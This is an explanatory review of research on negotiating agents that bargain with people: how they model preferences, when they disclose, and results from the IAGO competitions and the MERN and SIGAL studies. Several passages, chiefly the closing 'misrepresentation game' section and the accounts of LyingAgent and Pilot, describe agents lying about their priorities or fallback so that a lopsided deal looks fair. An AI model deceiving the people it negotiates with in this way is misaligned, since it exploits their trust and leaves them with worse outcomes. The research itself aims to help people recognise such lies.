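The agents use their models to make and judge offers. A typical offer gives the person one more unit of their supposed favourite and the agent one more unit of its own. If the agent thinks both want the same item, it tries to split what is left fairly. It accepts an offer only if it gains something and the person doesn't gain too much more than it does. The allowed margin equals the number of issues, so in the spice game an offer worth 7 points to the agent and 10 to the person passes this test. The agent then applies the same test to everything the two sides have provisionally agreed.

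What sets the agents apart is how they talk:

| | Nice | Nasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Free** | Pinocchio | Grumpy |
| **Strategic** | Merlin | Rumple |

All four agents practise reciprocal disclosure. If the person reveals their favourite item, the agent immediately and truthfully reveals its own. The free agents also answer direct questions, even if the person has told them nothing. The strategic agents, Merlin and Rumple, refuse to answer and reveal what they want only after the person has disclosed something.

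The nice and nasty agents were supposed to convey the same information in different tones. A nice agent apologises and says it doesn't think an offer is fair, while a nasty one just says "That's not fair." Nice agents look sad when they get a poor offer, and nasty ones look angry. Their messages don't always match in content, though. When the person goes quiet, a nice agent asks whether it can provide more information, but a nasty one asks, "Are you even still there?"

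### More talk, fewer deals

Mell and Gratch recruited 196 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each to one agent. Every agent introduced itself as an artificial intelligence called Brad. The table compares the strategic agents with the free ones. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and values around 0.2 to 0.5 are usually considered small to medium.

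| Outcome | With strategic agents | Test | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value | Lower | F(1, 194) = 5.89, p = .016 | 0.35 |
| Person's points | Lower | F(1, 194) = 6.64, p = .011 | 0.38 |
| Agent's points | Lower | F(1, 194) = 4.69, p = .032 | 0.31 |
| Games that ran out of time | More | χ²(1) = 5.74, p = .014 | – |
| Person's messages about preferences | More | F(1, 194) = 12.53, p = .001 | 0.43 |
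| Person's other messages | More | F(1, 194) = 4.95, p = .027 | 0.30 |
| Person's emotional expressions | More | F(1, 194) = 6.03, p = .015 | 0.34 |

Mell and Gratch attribute the loss of joint value to the games that ran out of time, in which each side gets only its fallback, for a total of 8 points. If a typical deal is worth 60 points and one more game in ten runs out of time, average joint value falls by about 5 points even if every completed deal is as good as before. Mell and Gratch don't report joint value for the completed games alone, so refusing to answer questions may have prevented deals without making the remaining ones worse.

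Time may have run out partly because the agents propose a deal only after rejecting one from the person or when the person asks them to. Someone who keeps asking a strategic agent what it wants can use up much of the ten minutes without getting an answer or an offer. The free agents' better results also fit Thompson's finding that joint outcomes improve even when only one side gives information.

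How much more the strategic agents learned is less clear. Mell and Gratch don't specify whether their count of preference messages includes questions, so part of the increase could come from people repeating a question that the agent had refused to answer. Longer games also leave more time for messages. And even if people did state more preferences, those statements couldn't have improved the agent's model in this game under the optimistic rule. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's disclosure policy changes how much people talk, but it can't show how useful the extra talk would be to an agent that needed it.

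Tone also affected the number of preference messages, which nasty language increased for the strategic agents and reduced for the free ones (F(1, 194) = 6.52, p = .011). Of the four agents, Rumple received the most messages of all kinds and Grumpy the fewest. Mell and Gratch mistakenly call Grumpy a nice agent when they report this, but their design lists it as nasty.

The nasty agents beat the person more often than the nice ones did (χ²(1) = 5.88, p = .011), but whether an agent was strategic made no reliable difference to who won. Few games had a winner: the agents won 30 and lost 26, which would leave 140 of the 196 tied, including those that ran out of time. Ties are to be expected when an agent keeps proposing one unit of spices for one unit of iron, since each is worth 4 points to the side that gets it. Winning is a poor measure of an agent's success here, because the strategic agents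 won about as often as the free ones but earned fewer points.

Mell and Gratch conclude that Rumple increased joint value and then claimed most of it, but their results don't support the increase. Strategic agents as a group lowered joint value, and the chart the paper cites shows how far each agent finished ahead of the person, not their combined score.

The stakes were very low. Participants were paid near the usual Mechanical Turk rate and received one lottery ticket per point towards a series of $10 bonuses. If 196 people averaged 30 points each, an extra 10 points would be worth less than 2 cents per prize. For such small sums, people might disclose more freely than they would when negotiating a salary, and they might be more willing to let time run out. Mell and Gratch also gave participants their priorities in a table of points, whereas people negotiating in their own lives may not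 know their priorities so exactly.

### Reading and sending information through offers

Pinocchio learns nothing from a person who doesn't use the preference menu, so Johnson and Gratch extended it for their salary negotiation study. The extended agent could infer people's preferences from their offers, show its own priorities through the offers it made, or do both.

Participants played job applicants, and the agent played a human resources manager. They negotiated salary, stock options, bonuses and vacation, each with ten levels. Each level of salary was worth 5 points to both sides, and each level of stock options was worth 2 points to both, so trading one for the other could not raise their joint value. Each level of bonuses was worth 3 points to the person and 1 to the agent, and each level of vacation was worth 1 point to the person and 3 to the agent. Joint value therefore rose by 2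 points with each level of bonuses that went to the person and each level of vacation that went to the agent.

No simple guess works well here. An agent that assumes the person shares its ranking is right that salary comes first, but gets the other three issues in reverse order. An agent that assumes the opposite ranking gets those three in the right order but puts salary last. Each guess gets three of the six pairwise comparisons right, so the optimistic rule's perfect score in the spice game came from that game's payoffs.

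These agents keep a running count for each issue instead of eliminating possible rankings. An issue gains a point when the person ranks it above another and loses one when they rank it below another, so a single false statement shifts the estimate a little but doesn't permanently rule out the true ranking. For offers, the agent divides the number of levels the person claims on an issue by the number they leave. Claiming eight levels of bonuses and leaving two gives a ratio of 4, and an even split gives 1. The version that uses both statements and offers averages the two sets of weights. If two issues tie, the agent assumes the person ranks them in the same order as it does.

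Agents that read people's offers ranked their priorities more accurately (F(1, 229) = 11.22, p = .001), but the greater accuracy raised joint value only when the agent's own offers revealed little (p = .044). When the agent's offers revealed a lot, joint value may have fallen slightly, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .075). Joint value was highest with agents that revealed their own priorities through offers and ignored what people's offers revealed.

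To vary how much its offers revealed, the agent first listed the efficient offers that would give it about 60 per cent of the total, according to its current model. It then chose either the one with the most even levels or the one that best showed its priorities. Johnson and Gratch give the example of two offers that propose these levels for the person:

| | Salary | Bonuses | Stock options | Vacation |
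|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals little | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reveals a lot | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

They treat the two offers as equally good for the agent. In their payoff table, though, the revealing offer gives the agent 3 fewer points and the person 7 more, mostly because it gives up three levels of bonuses, which the agent hardly values. The person can benefit from such an offer without working out why the agent made it. On average, people earned 40.8 points when the agent's offers revealed its priorities and 36.3 when they didn't. Joint value rose by less, about 4 points, equivalent to moving one level of bonuses and one of vacation to whichever side valued them more.

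The evidence that revealing offers confused people is weaker. Johnson and Gratch report F(1, 187) = 1.458 with p = .002 for this effect, but an F value that small would give a p of about .23, so one of the numbers must be wrong. People's ratings are still consistent with confusion. They rated the revealing offers as less realistic than the others (4.52 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). When the agent learned only from statements, people were also less satisfied with their final deal if its offers were revealing (4.98 against 5.65), even though this group earned the most. Johnson and Gratch suggest that the agent could explain what it is doing, for example by remarking that the person is conceding vacation days and asking whether they care less about them.

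People also often fail to use what they learn. In *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating*, Johnson, Roediger and colleagues (2019) used preference models to diagnose students' mistakes. These included not asking for useful information and not acting on the information they got.

### What competing agents did with people's answers

In 2017, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest between programs that bargain with each other, added a league for agents that bargain with people. Teams build their agents on IAGO, starting from Pinocchio's code, and the organisers test each agent on about 25 people. Mell (2017) announced the first league's winners in *IAGO Platform* in August 2017, and the results appeared in 2018. The winners were LyingAgent, which scored the most points, and Wotan, the best-liked entry.

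The first league gave little sign that agents benefited from people's answers. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) found no significant link, for most agents, between the number of truthful preference statements an agent received and its score. One agent, Elphaba, tended to score lower when it received more statements. LyingAgent was the exception. When it made many offers, it scored well if people had told it a lot about their preferences and badly if they hadn't. It pretended to want the same things as the person, so it needed to learn what those things were. With only about 25 people per agent and many comparisons, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

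Cena, the runner-up on points, pressured people by opening with a demand for 90 per cent of the total value and using angry language. It beat Pinocchio by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 9.6 for LyingAgent. Another agent, Murphy, filled gaps in the opposite way to Pinocchio, tending to assume the worst about what people wanted. Murphy won no prize, but it also differed from Pinocchio in other ways, including telling jokes, so its result is not a fair test of pessimism.

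From 2018, each person played three games in a row against the same agent, so how people felt after one game could affect the agent's results in the next. Three of the new agents, Keni, Quirinal and Morty, modelled people's preferences from their offers, and Morty deliberately stalled in the first game to gather information. The winner, Equalist, used a simpler strategy of giving people a very good deal in the first game and asking for one in return in the second. Its average score rose from 24.5 to 36.1 between those games. Over the three games, it averaged 89.7 points, against 72.8 for Pinocchio. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand they owe a favour but lose track of how large it was.

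In 2019, the two best agents directed how people disclosed their preferences. Draft required people to describe their preferences in a set order. Dona told people to answer its questions with the emoji buttons, which changed how they used the interface. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, concluded that people tend to go along when an agent changes the rules of the conversation. The organisers decided that future agents would have to work with an interface fixed at the start, and that people could set their own preferences.

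Pilot, which won in 2020, pressed people to share some of their preferences before it would discuss offers. Chawla and Lucas (*Pilot*, 2020) based this on evidence from earlier leagues that people mostly tell the truth and make few offers. Pilot could then open with a high demand that was more likely to succeed than asking for everything. It also asked for a favour only after hearing some preferences, so that if the person agreed, it could immediately propose a full deal that was good for Pilot.

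Pilot's disclosure policy is nearly the reverse of Merlin's and Rumple's. Those agents refuse direct questions but reveal something whenever the person does. Pilot answers questions about its preferences truthfully but volunteers nothing, so even a person who discloses all their own preferences learns none of Pilot's unless they ask.

Pilot is less truthful about its fallback. If asked, it reports 1.5 times the real figure, so with the spice game's fallback of 4 points it would claim to have 6. The rules allowed this. The call for entries (Mell, 2020, *CFP Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (Human-Agent League)*) even listed lying about preferences as a tactic agents could use.

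Besides asking first, Pilot primed people to cooperate by reminding them that joint decisions would determine both sides' points, made only complete offers to save time, and showed anger in the last game when it rejected an offer. Chawla and Lucas didn't test Pilot's features separately, so any of these could have contributed as much to its win as asking first.

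## An agent that learns when to reveal: MERN

The designers of the IAGO agents fixed in advance when their agents would disclose something. An agent can instead decide what to disclose by predicting how the person will react. *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2013) introduced an agent that does this, called MERN (Maximal Expectation-based Revelation and Negotiation agent).

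MERN learns what resources the person holds and how people tend to behave, and uses this instead of a model of the person's preferences. It predicts what a person will disclose partly from its own disclosures and offers, which the IAGO agents' models don't take into account.

### A game with hidden chips

Peled and colleagues study "revelation games", in which players can truthfully disclose private information while negotiating. In their game, two players try to reach the same goal square on a board of coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Each player starts with 16 chips, lacks some that are needed to reach the goal, and holds the ones the other player lacks. Both can see the whole board, but not each other's chips.

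The game lasts up to five rounds, and each round has three phases:

1. Both players choose, at the same time, which of their chips to reveal, if any. They can reveal only chips they really have.
2. One player proposes an exchange. They can ask for any chips but can offer only those they have revealed. If the other player rejects the proposal, that player can make a counter-proposal.
3. Both players can move towards the goal.

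The players take turns proposing first. At the end, each gets 60 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over, and loses 10 for every square they are short of it. Someone who reaches the goal with 11 chips left scores 60 + 55 = 115.

In MERN's game, unlike the spice game, anyone can work out what a player wants, because the board shows which colours each player needs. What each player has to give is hidden until that player reveals it. Disclosures are provable, so MERN never has to deal with a lie. Players can offer only what they have revealed, which gives them a reason to disclose that most negotiations lack.

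### Predicting the person, then looking ahead

MERN uses separate models to predict which chips a person will reveal (right 72 per cent of the time), what exchange they will propose (68 per cent) and whether they will accept an offer (71 per cent).

There are too many possible sets of chips to predict each one separately, so the models group disclosures by how many chips are useful to the agent, to the person and to neither. If the agent needs red and grey chips, revealing one of each counts the same as revealing two reds.

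The predictions are based on the round number, the offers the person has accepted and rejected, the chips each side still needs, and running totals of the useful and useless chips each side has revealed. Since the totals include the agent's own disclosures, the models can learn people's tendency to reveal more to an agent that has revealed more. Both sides reveal at the same time, so what MERN reveals in one round can affect the person's offers and answers in that round, but their disclosures only from the next round on.

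An accuracy of 71 per cent in predicting whether people will accept an offer is modest. People playing each other rejected 64 per cent of offers, so always predicting rejection would have been almost as accurate in those games. But MERN relies on the predicted probabilities, which can be useful even when many of the yes-or-no predictions are wrong.

To choose a move, MERN searches through what could happen next. At each of its own choices it assumes that it will take the best option, and at each of the person's choices it averages over what they might do, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The expected value of an offer is then

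$$EU = p\,V_{\text{accept}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{reject}}$$

where *p* is the chance that the person accepts, and the two *V*s are the scores MERN expects after an acceptance and after a rejection. A disclosure has no value of its own in this calculation. MERN values it by the best offer it could make afterwards, averaged over what the person might reveal in the same phase.

The possibilities multiply too quickly for MERN to search to the end of the game, so it searches two steps ahead and estimates its final score from there. It predicts one score for reaching the goal and another for falling short, and weights each score by the probability of that outcome.

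### Reactions to moves that people seldom make

An agent that compares possible moves has to predict how people would react to each one, including moves that are rare in games between people. Peled and colleagues therefore had 39 people play against a scripted agent, to collect responses to offers and disclosures that no person had made. They trained the models on these games and two thirds of the 45 games between people, for a total of 69 games, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 97.

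*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) formally states the underlying requirement for a different problem, in which a program decides whether to show a person extra information before a decision. One condition, called positivity, is that every kind of case must have some chance of appearing in the data both with and without disclosure. If nobody ever reveals a red chip in the first round, for example, more games of the same sort won't show how people respond when somebody does. A scripted opponent can fill such gaps, but only for the moves in its script. For everything else, MERN has to extrapolate from situations that its models treat as similar.

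### Hard offers first, a generous one last

Peled and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared 24 games played against MERN with the 15 games between people that they had kept out of the training data.

| | Person against person | Person against MERN |
|---|---|---|
| Person's average score | 63.97 | 85.83 |
| MERN's average score | – | 101.88 |
| Joint value | 127.17 | 187.71 |

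MERN reached the goal in 96 per cent of its games, while people playing each other did so 60 per cent of the time. Peled and colleagues report that MERN and its human partners both scored significantly more than people playing each other. The evidence is weaker for the partners: an ordinary t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p of about .08. (The paper also used rank tests, which can give a different answer.)

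In the first four rounds, MERN's offers would have given it an average of 32.7 points more than the person. In the fifth round, they would have given the person 42.5 points more than MERN. For example, one first-round offer was worth 115 points to MERN and 25 to the person, which would have left the person short of the goal. One fifth-round offer was worth 80 points to MERN and 125 to the person.

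The expected-value formula explains the switch. Suppose people accept the hard offer 20 per cent of the time and the generous one 80 per cent. Early on, MERN's expected score after a rejection might still be 90 points, because several rounds remain. In the last round it might be only 40.

| | Hard offer (115 points to MERN) | Generous offer (80 points to MERN) |
|---|---|---|
| Early round | 0.2 × 115 + 0.8 × 90 = 95 | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82 |
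| Last round | 0.2 × 115 + 0.8 × 40 = 55 | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 |

The probabilities and the values after rejection are invented, but any numbers of this kind lead to the same pattern, and nobody had to program MERN to start out tough and relent later.

People accepted only 19 per cent of MERN's 44 offers, or about eight, compared with 36 per cent of offers from other people. Yet MERN reached the goal in 23 of 24 games, which is impossible without a trade, so in most games it must have got the chips it needed by accepting a proposal from the person. Peled and colleagues emphasise that people accepted 88 per cent of MERN's hard offers when it had turned down their proposals in the first four rounds, but with so few offers accepted overall, this can describe only a minority of the games.

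People's offers to MERN were worth an average of 68 points to it, while their offers to each other were worth an average of 38 points to the recipient. Their offers to MERN were also more often Pareto-efficient (42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent). MERN's toughness seems to have helped it largely by changing what people offered.

The people MERN faced therefore also behaved differently from many of those it had learned from. Peled and colleagues assessed its models by cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the data already collected, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well MERN predicted the people it faced.

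Hard offers can also succeed when programs bargain with each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three players traded chips whose values were private. Bayesian agents, which ruled out possible values whenever another player's acceptance or rejection contradicted them, captured 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gains, more than groups of people did. They usually asked for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused. But each kind of player traded only with its own kind, and Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the same success in real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. MERN did face people, but each person played it only once and so could not retaliate in a later game.

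### The all-or-nothing predecessor

Peled and colleagues credit part of MERN's success to revealing its chips gradually. However, they don't report how many chips it revealed or test versions that revealed all or none of them, so its offers alone might account for the result.

An earlier agent, SIGAL, did get such a test. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011), in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, designed SIGAL for a game in which players see each other's chips but don't know which of two squares is the other's goal. The hidden goal is closer to a hidden preference, because it determines which chips a player wants. Before bargaining, each player either reveals their goal or keeps it secret. One player then makes an offer, and the other can reply with a single counter-offer.

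SIGAL's model predicted that revealing its own goal would make little difference, so Peled and colleagues ran one version that always revealed it and another that never did. The first averaged 114 points and the second 118, a difference that could be due to chance. The person's disclosure did affect SIGAL's behavior. On one board, the version that kept its own goal secret had in effect learned from its training data to ask for 125 points if the person had revealed their goal and 115 if they hadn't.

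In the games used for training, people revealed their goals 37 to 46 per cent of the time, and most often when they were two chips short. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014), a longer version of the study under the same title, shows that there is an equilibrium in which everyone reveals on the board where some players lack two chips and others only one. A player who kept quiet would look like someone who needed only one chip, and would get an offer based on that need. In practice, in more than half of games on this board, players hid their goal and asked for more chips than they needed.

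An agent that followed the equilibrium strategies did badly. When it made the last offer, it proposed an average gain of 215 points for itself and 25 for the person, and people rejected 54 per cent of these offers even though they gained nothing by refusing. This is a good reason for an agent to learn from how people actually play instead of relying on equilibrium strategies.

People may also disclose more if asked. Dsouza, Gal and colleagues found in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation* that most people agreed to reveal their goals when asked, and that this led to better agreements. MERN and SIGAL can't ask, so they can only reveal something and see what the person does.

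### From five rounds to two

A model of people's behavior holds for the conditions in which it was learned. When Peled and colleagues shortened the game from five rounds to two without changing MERN's models, the agent's average score fell from 101.88 to 64.44.

The likely reason is that round 2 is the last chance for a deal in the short game, while a player who rejects an offer in round 2 of the five-round data has three more rounds to find a better one. The running totals of chips revealed and offers rejected also have less time to build up in the short game, so the same total can correspond to a different stage of the negotiation.

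Peled and colleagues improved the models without collecting new data. They cut the five-round games into two-round segments, recalculated the totals within each segment and retrained the models. MERN's average rose to 84.41. If the person rejected its first offer, MERN now made a generous one in the second round, and people accepted 52 per cent of its offers.

Part of the original fall occurred because the short game is harder for everyone. People playing each other averaged only 33.12 points in it.

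| | MERN | People playing each other | MERN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds | 101.88 | 63.97 | 37.91 |
| Two rounds, original models | 64.44 | 33.12 | 31.32 |
| Two rounds, models from recut data | 84.41 | 33.12 | 51.29 |

The better evidence is therefore the gain from recutting the data, which comes from comparing two versions of MERN in the same game. The comparison uses 18 games before the change and 17 after. Peled and colleagues report p = .015 for MERN's score, but a t-test on the published figures gives about .16. The evidence for the rise in joint value, from 112.78 to 173.82, is stronger.

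People's decisions depend on who is playing as well as on the rules. In the SIGAL study, Mechanical Turk workers accepted 75 per cent of first-round offers, while students accepted 59 per cent. Peled and colleagues also found considerable differences between countries and suggested training a separate model for each.

A change of opponent can matter less. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people in a phone game. A scripted travel agent showed the player one review of a hotel, and the player decided whether to book. Models trained on 34 people who had played against one set of six agents predicted decisions against a different set with 80.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.8 per cent for models trained on the same number of people who had played against that second set.

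The gap is small partly because many of the decisions were easy to predict. On the hardest 15 per cent, a model trained on all the data from the first set of agents was right only 53.7 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues then added simulated games to the training data, pairing simulated players with agents drawn at random from 1,179 strategies. This raised the model's accuracy on those decisions to 60.8 per cent. Training on the simulated games alone worked worse than training on the human games.

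## An agent that asks questions and answers falsely: the misrepresentation game

MERN can reveal only chips it really holds, but an agent that talks about its priorities can lie about them. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out how such an agent should lie to an honest person if its only goal is to maximise its own score. The agent should learn the person's priorities and then claim false ones that make a lopsided deal look fair. In the simplest version of the problem, its best strategy is to claim exactly the same priorities as the person, which is the fixed-pie lie. Gratch and colleagues wanted to help people recognise such lies and to build computer opponents that students of negotiation could practise against.

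### Pretending to disagree

People used a similar tactic long before agents did. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied negotiations with a "common-value" issue, on which both sides want the same outcome. For example, an employer and a job applicant might both want an early start date. If the applicant notices this first, they can ask for a late start, pretend that agreeing to an early one is a concession, and demand a higher salary in return.

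Participants in the laboratory simulation used this tactic in 28 per cent of their negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other side happened to offer it. The tactic was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own result, and less common when both sides had realised that they agreed. It led to favourable outcomes, though these were predicted better by how high negotiators aimed than by how accurately they read the other side.

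Gratch and colleagues give an example with three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at $5, while a woman values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the other four pieces, which gives them $20 each. Instead, she tells him she likes all fruit equally, and proposes to take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He gets $15 and believes she does too, but she gets $30.

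### The best lie when the agent knows the person's priorities

To find the best lie in general, Gratch and colleagues assume that each side only ranks the issues. With *N* issues, a unit of the top one is worth *N* points, a unit of the next is worth *N* − 1, and so on down to 1. Let *a* stand for the agent's true weights, *b* for the person's and *ā* for the weights that the agent claims to have. The agent gets a quantity *x* of each issue, the person gets *y*, and *L* is the amount available. The agent chooses the claim that maximises its true score,

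$$\sum_i a_i x_i$$

where the deal itself is a solution to a second problem:

$$\max_{x,y} \sum_i \bar a_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \bar a_i x_i \le \sum_i b_i y_i, \quad x_i + y_i \le L_i$$

In the second problem, the person will accept a deal only if it looks efficient and the agent does not appear to get more than the person does. If several deals meet both conditions, the agent can propose the one that is best under its true preferences.

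This model of the person assumes that they consider equal scores fair, prefer efficient deals, tell the truth and believe what the agent says. These are strong assumptions, but fixed-pie bias makes the last one more plausible for this particular lie. "People tend to believe we're fighting over the same things," Gratch told Good (2016) in *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*.

A companion report by Nguyen and Gratch proves that claiming to have the same priorities as the person is optimal when the agent knows those priorities and every issue has the same number of units. If the goods can be divided, splitting everything evenly would give each side half of its possible points, so a deal that looks both efficient and fair must give the person at least half, whatever the agent claims. When the agent claims the person's priorities, every division appears efficient, because one side's gain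 appears to be the other's loss. The agent can therefore choose its favourite of all the divisions that leave the person with half.

In the spice game, honest trading gives each side 35 points. An agent that falsely claims to rank the items as the person does could offer the person all the spices and two bananas, and keep three bananas, all the gold and all the iron.

| | Person's points | Agent's points |
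|---|---|---|
| Honest trade | 35 | 35 |
| Lie, as it appears to the person | 26 | 24 |
| Lie, in fact | 26 | 41 |

The person even seems to come out slightly ahead. Joint value falls from 70 to 67 because three bananas go to the side that values them less.

Copying the person's priorities is not always optimal when the issues differ in size. Suppose the two sides are dividing three apples and one pear, and both value an apple at 2 points and the pear at 1. The agent really does share the person's priorities, so copying them means telling the truth, and each side gets 3.5 points. If the agent claims to prefer pears, it can take the pear and one and a third apples. Both sides then appear to get 3.33 points, but the agent really gets 3.67. It gains because appearing to value apples less makes it seem to need more of them for an equal share. Gratch and colleagues still suggest copying as a rule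 of thumb, since it seems to work in a wide range of bargaining tasks.

The restriction to rankings limits the harm a lie can do. *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, considers a liar who can claim any numbers. If the liar knows an honest party's values, and both have agreed on a formula for choosing a fair outcome, the liar can get any outcome the formula allows by claiming values that lead to it. In the spice game, the agent could claim to value each item at a tenth of what the person does. Equal scores would then require giving the agent ten elevenths of everything, leaving the person with about 4.5 points, barely more than the fallback of 4. A person might well find such a claim suspicious, but a false ranking looks like any other ranking.

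Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 ways two parties can rank five issues. Lying never hurt the agent. When the goods could be divided, lying always helped unless the two sides had the same priorities, and the person always ended up with 7.5 of a possible 15 points. When each issue was a single item that had to go to one side or the other, lying sometimes made no difference.

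### Choosing questions by regret

An agent that doesn't know the person's priorities has to ask about them. Gratch and colleagues illustrate this with one pear, one banana and one apple, which are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to the agent and 1, 2 and 3 to the person. If both are honest and can cut the banana in half, each takes their favourite fruit and half the banana, for 4 points each. A lying agent claims to have the same preferences as the person, then offers the apple and keeps the pear and banana. Each side appears to get 3 points, but the agent actually gets 5. The total is 8 points in both cases, so the lie moves one point from the person to the agent.

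Suppose the agent has asked one question and knows only that the person prefers apples to bananas. Three preference orders remain possible, and the best offer depends on which is true. The table gives the agent's true score for two offers, assuming it claims to have the same order as the person and no fruit is split.

| Person's order | Give the apple only | Give the apple and banana |
|---|---|---|
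| Apples, bananas, pears | 5 | 3 |
| Apples, pears, bananas | 5 | 3 |
| Pears, apples, bananas | 0 (rejected) | 3 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3 |
| Maximum regret | 3 | 2 |

Regret is what the agent loses by making this offer instead of the best one for the person's true order. An offer's maximum regret is its largest possible loss over all the orders that remain:

$$MR(o) = \max_{h \in H} \left[ V(o^*_h, h) - V(o, h) \right]$$

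Here *H* is the set of remaining orders, *V*(*o*, *h*) is the agent's score from offer *o* if the person's order is *h*, and *o*\**ₕ* is the best offer for that order. An agent that maximizes its average score would offer only the apple, while one that follows the minimax regret rule, which limits its worst loss, would offer the banana too.

Regret also helps the agent choose its next question. It could ask whether the person prefers pears to apples. If so, the third order is true. If not, one of the first two is true, and the same offer is best for both. Regret therefore falls to zero either way. The agent could instead ask whether the person prefers bananas to pears. A "yes" would leave only the first order, but a "no" would leave the second and third, with a maximum regret of 2. Both questions separate one order from the other two, so an agent that only counted the orders it could rule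 out would rate them equally.

Lu and Boutilier (2011) developed the method in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* to find the winner of an election without asking voters for complete rankings. Their program tracks the candidate with the lowest maximum regret and the rival that could beat that candidate by the most. It then asks a voter for the comparison that could most narrow the gap between the two, and stops when the regret is low enough.

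Lu and Boutilier tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The program needed an average of 11.8 comparisons per person to identify the winner with certainty, compared with 20.6 when it chose questions at random. An efficient sorting method would have needed 25 comparisons per person to work out everyone's full ranking. On 3,662 ballots from a 2002 election in Dublin, about six questions per voter cut the maximum regret to 18 per cent of its starting value.

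A negotiating agent is unlikely to cut its questions by this much, because it has only one person to ask. An election program can spread its questions over thousands of voters and skip those whose answers wouldn't matter. Unlike voters, the person negotiating with the agent may also expect to be told something in return.

### The price of a question

Gratch and colleagues assume that people insist on reciprocal disclosure, so the agent must state a preference of its own for every question it asks, and a false statement can limit what it does later. Suppose an agent that likes apples least claims to like them best, and then learns that the person likes them least too. It must either accept apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied.

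The agent can avoid this trap by letting the person answer first. Gratch and colleagues consider two deceptive ways to respond:

- **Copying:** if the person prefers apples to oranges, the agent says that it does too.
- **Saying as little as possible:** the agent chooses the statement that leaves the person with the largest possible regret. If the person has just compared apples and oranges, it might say something about bananas and pears.

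Copying can commit the agent to a lie from its first answer. The second approach tries to give true but unhelpful answers, as people do when they deflect awkward questions, so the agent can still switch to honesty later.

The simplest stopping rule is to set a threshold and make an offer once regret falls below it. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, developed a rule that weighs each question against its cost. The agent asks only if

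$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\text{value of the best plan after answer } r\right] - \text{value of the best plan now} > \text{cost of asking}$$

In their example, an agent trades energy on behalf of a homeowner called Alice and has two possible deals, A and B, to offer a neighbour one after the other. Suppose deal A is worth 0.7 to Alice on a scale from 0 to 1. Deal B is worth between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely, so it is worth 0.75 on average and the agent plans to offer it first. The agent could ask Alice whether deal B is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the plan stays the same. If she says no, deal B is worth only 0.625 on average, and the agent should offer deal A first.

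If the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of accepting either deal, changing the order after a "no" gains 0.048. Alice says no half the time, so the question is worth 0.024, and the agent should ask it only if the bother to her is less than that. If the first deal were worth 0.6 to her, neither answer would change the plan, so the question would be worthless.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three simulated negotiations with 258 possible questions. It beat agents that always chose the question that came closest to halving their uncertainty, whatever the questions cost. It also did significantly better than asking nothing when each question cost less than 6 per cent of the user's maximum gain.

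However, the rule was designed for an agent questioning its own user. Alice wants her agent to know the truth, and the only drawback of asking is that it bothers her. A person on the other side may answer falsely, and the agent may have to disclose something in return. The agent would have to estimate the harm from that disclosure by how it changes the offers the person will accept. The rule also needs a probability for each answer, while minimax regret needs only a list of what is still possible.

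Gratch and colleagues explored the tradeoff in a simulated negotiation over five issues. The agent and the simulated person had opposite priorities, the case in which a trade offers the most gain. The agent asked between one and ten questions and then made one offer. Ten questions cover every pair of issues, enough to reveal the person's full order of priorities. The simulated person answered truthfully and accepted only offers that looked fair given what the agent had disclosed.

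After a few questions, both deceptive approaches earned more than an honest agent that disclosed whatever was most helpful. Copying did best once the agent knew the person's full order, but honesty did best in some intermediate rounds. This may be because the copying agent has by then claimed to want several of the person's favourites, which limits the offers that look fair, but doesn't yet know enough to find the best of those offers. The honest agent's disclosures help explain the trade it wants.

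Copying did better overall than saying as little as possible, though the latter might seem more sophisticated because the agent calculates the effect of each statement. Gratch and colleagues explain that the agent knows too little at first to judge which statements will be useful later, and can limit its own options.

### People's reactions to the lie

To test whether the lie would deceive people, Gratch and colleagues asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Each participant read a conversation between themselves and an opponent, then said whether they would accept the opponent's offer. Every version had the same offer, which favoured the opponent, and only the opponent's statements about its own priorities differed. Participants also rated the offer and the opponent on five-point scales.

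| Opponent's disclosure | Accepted | Fairness of offer | Satisfaction | Trust in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (same priorities as the participant) | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

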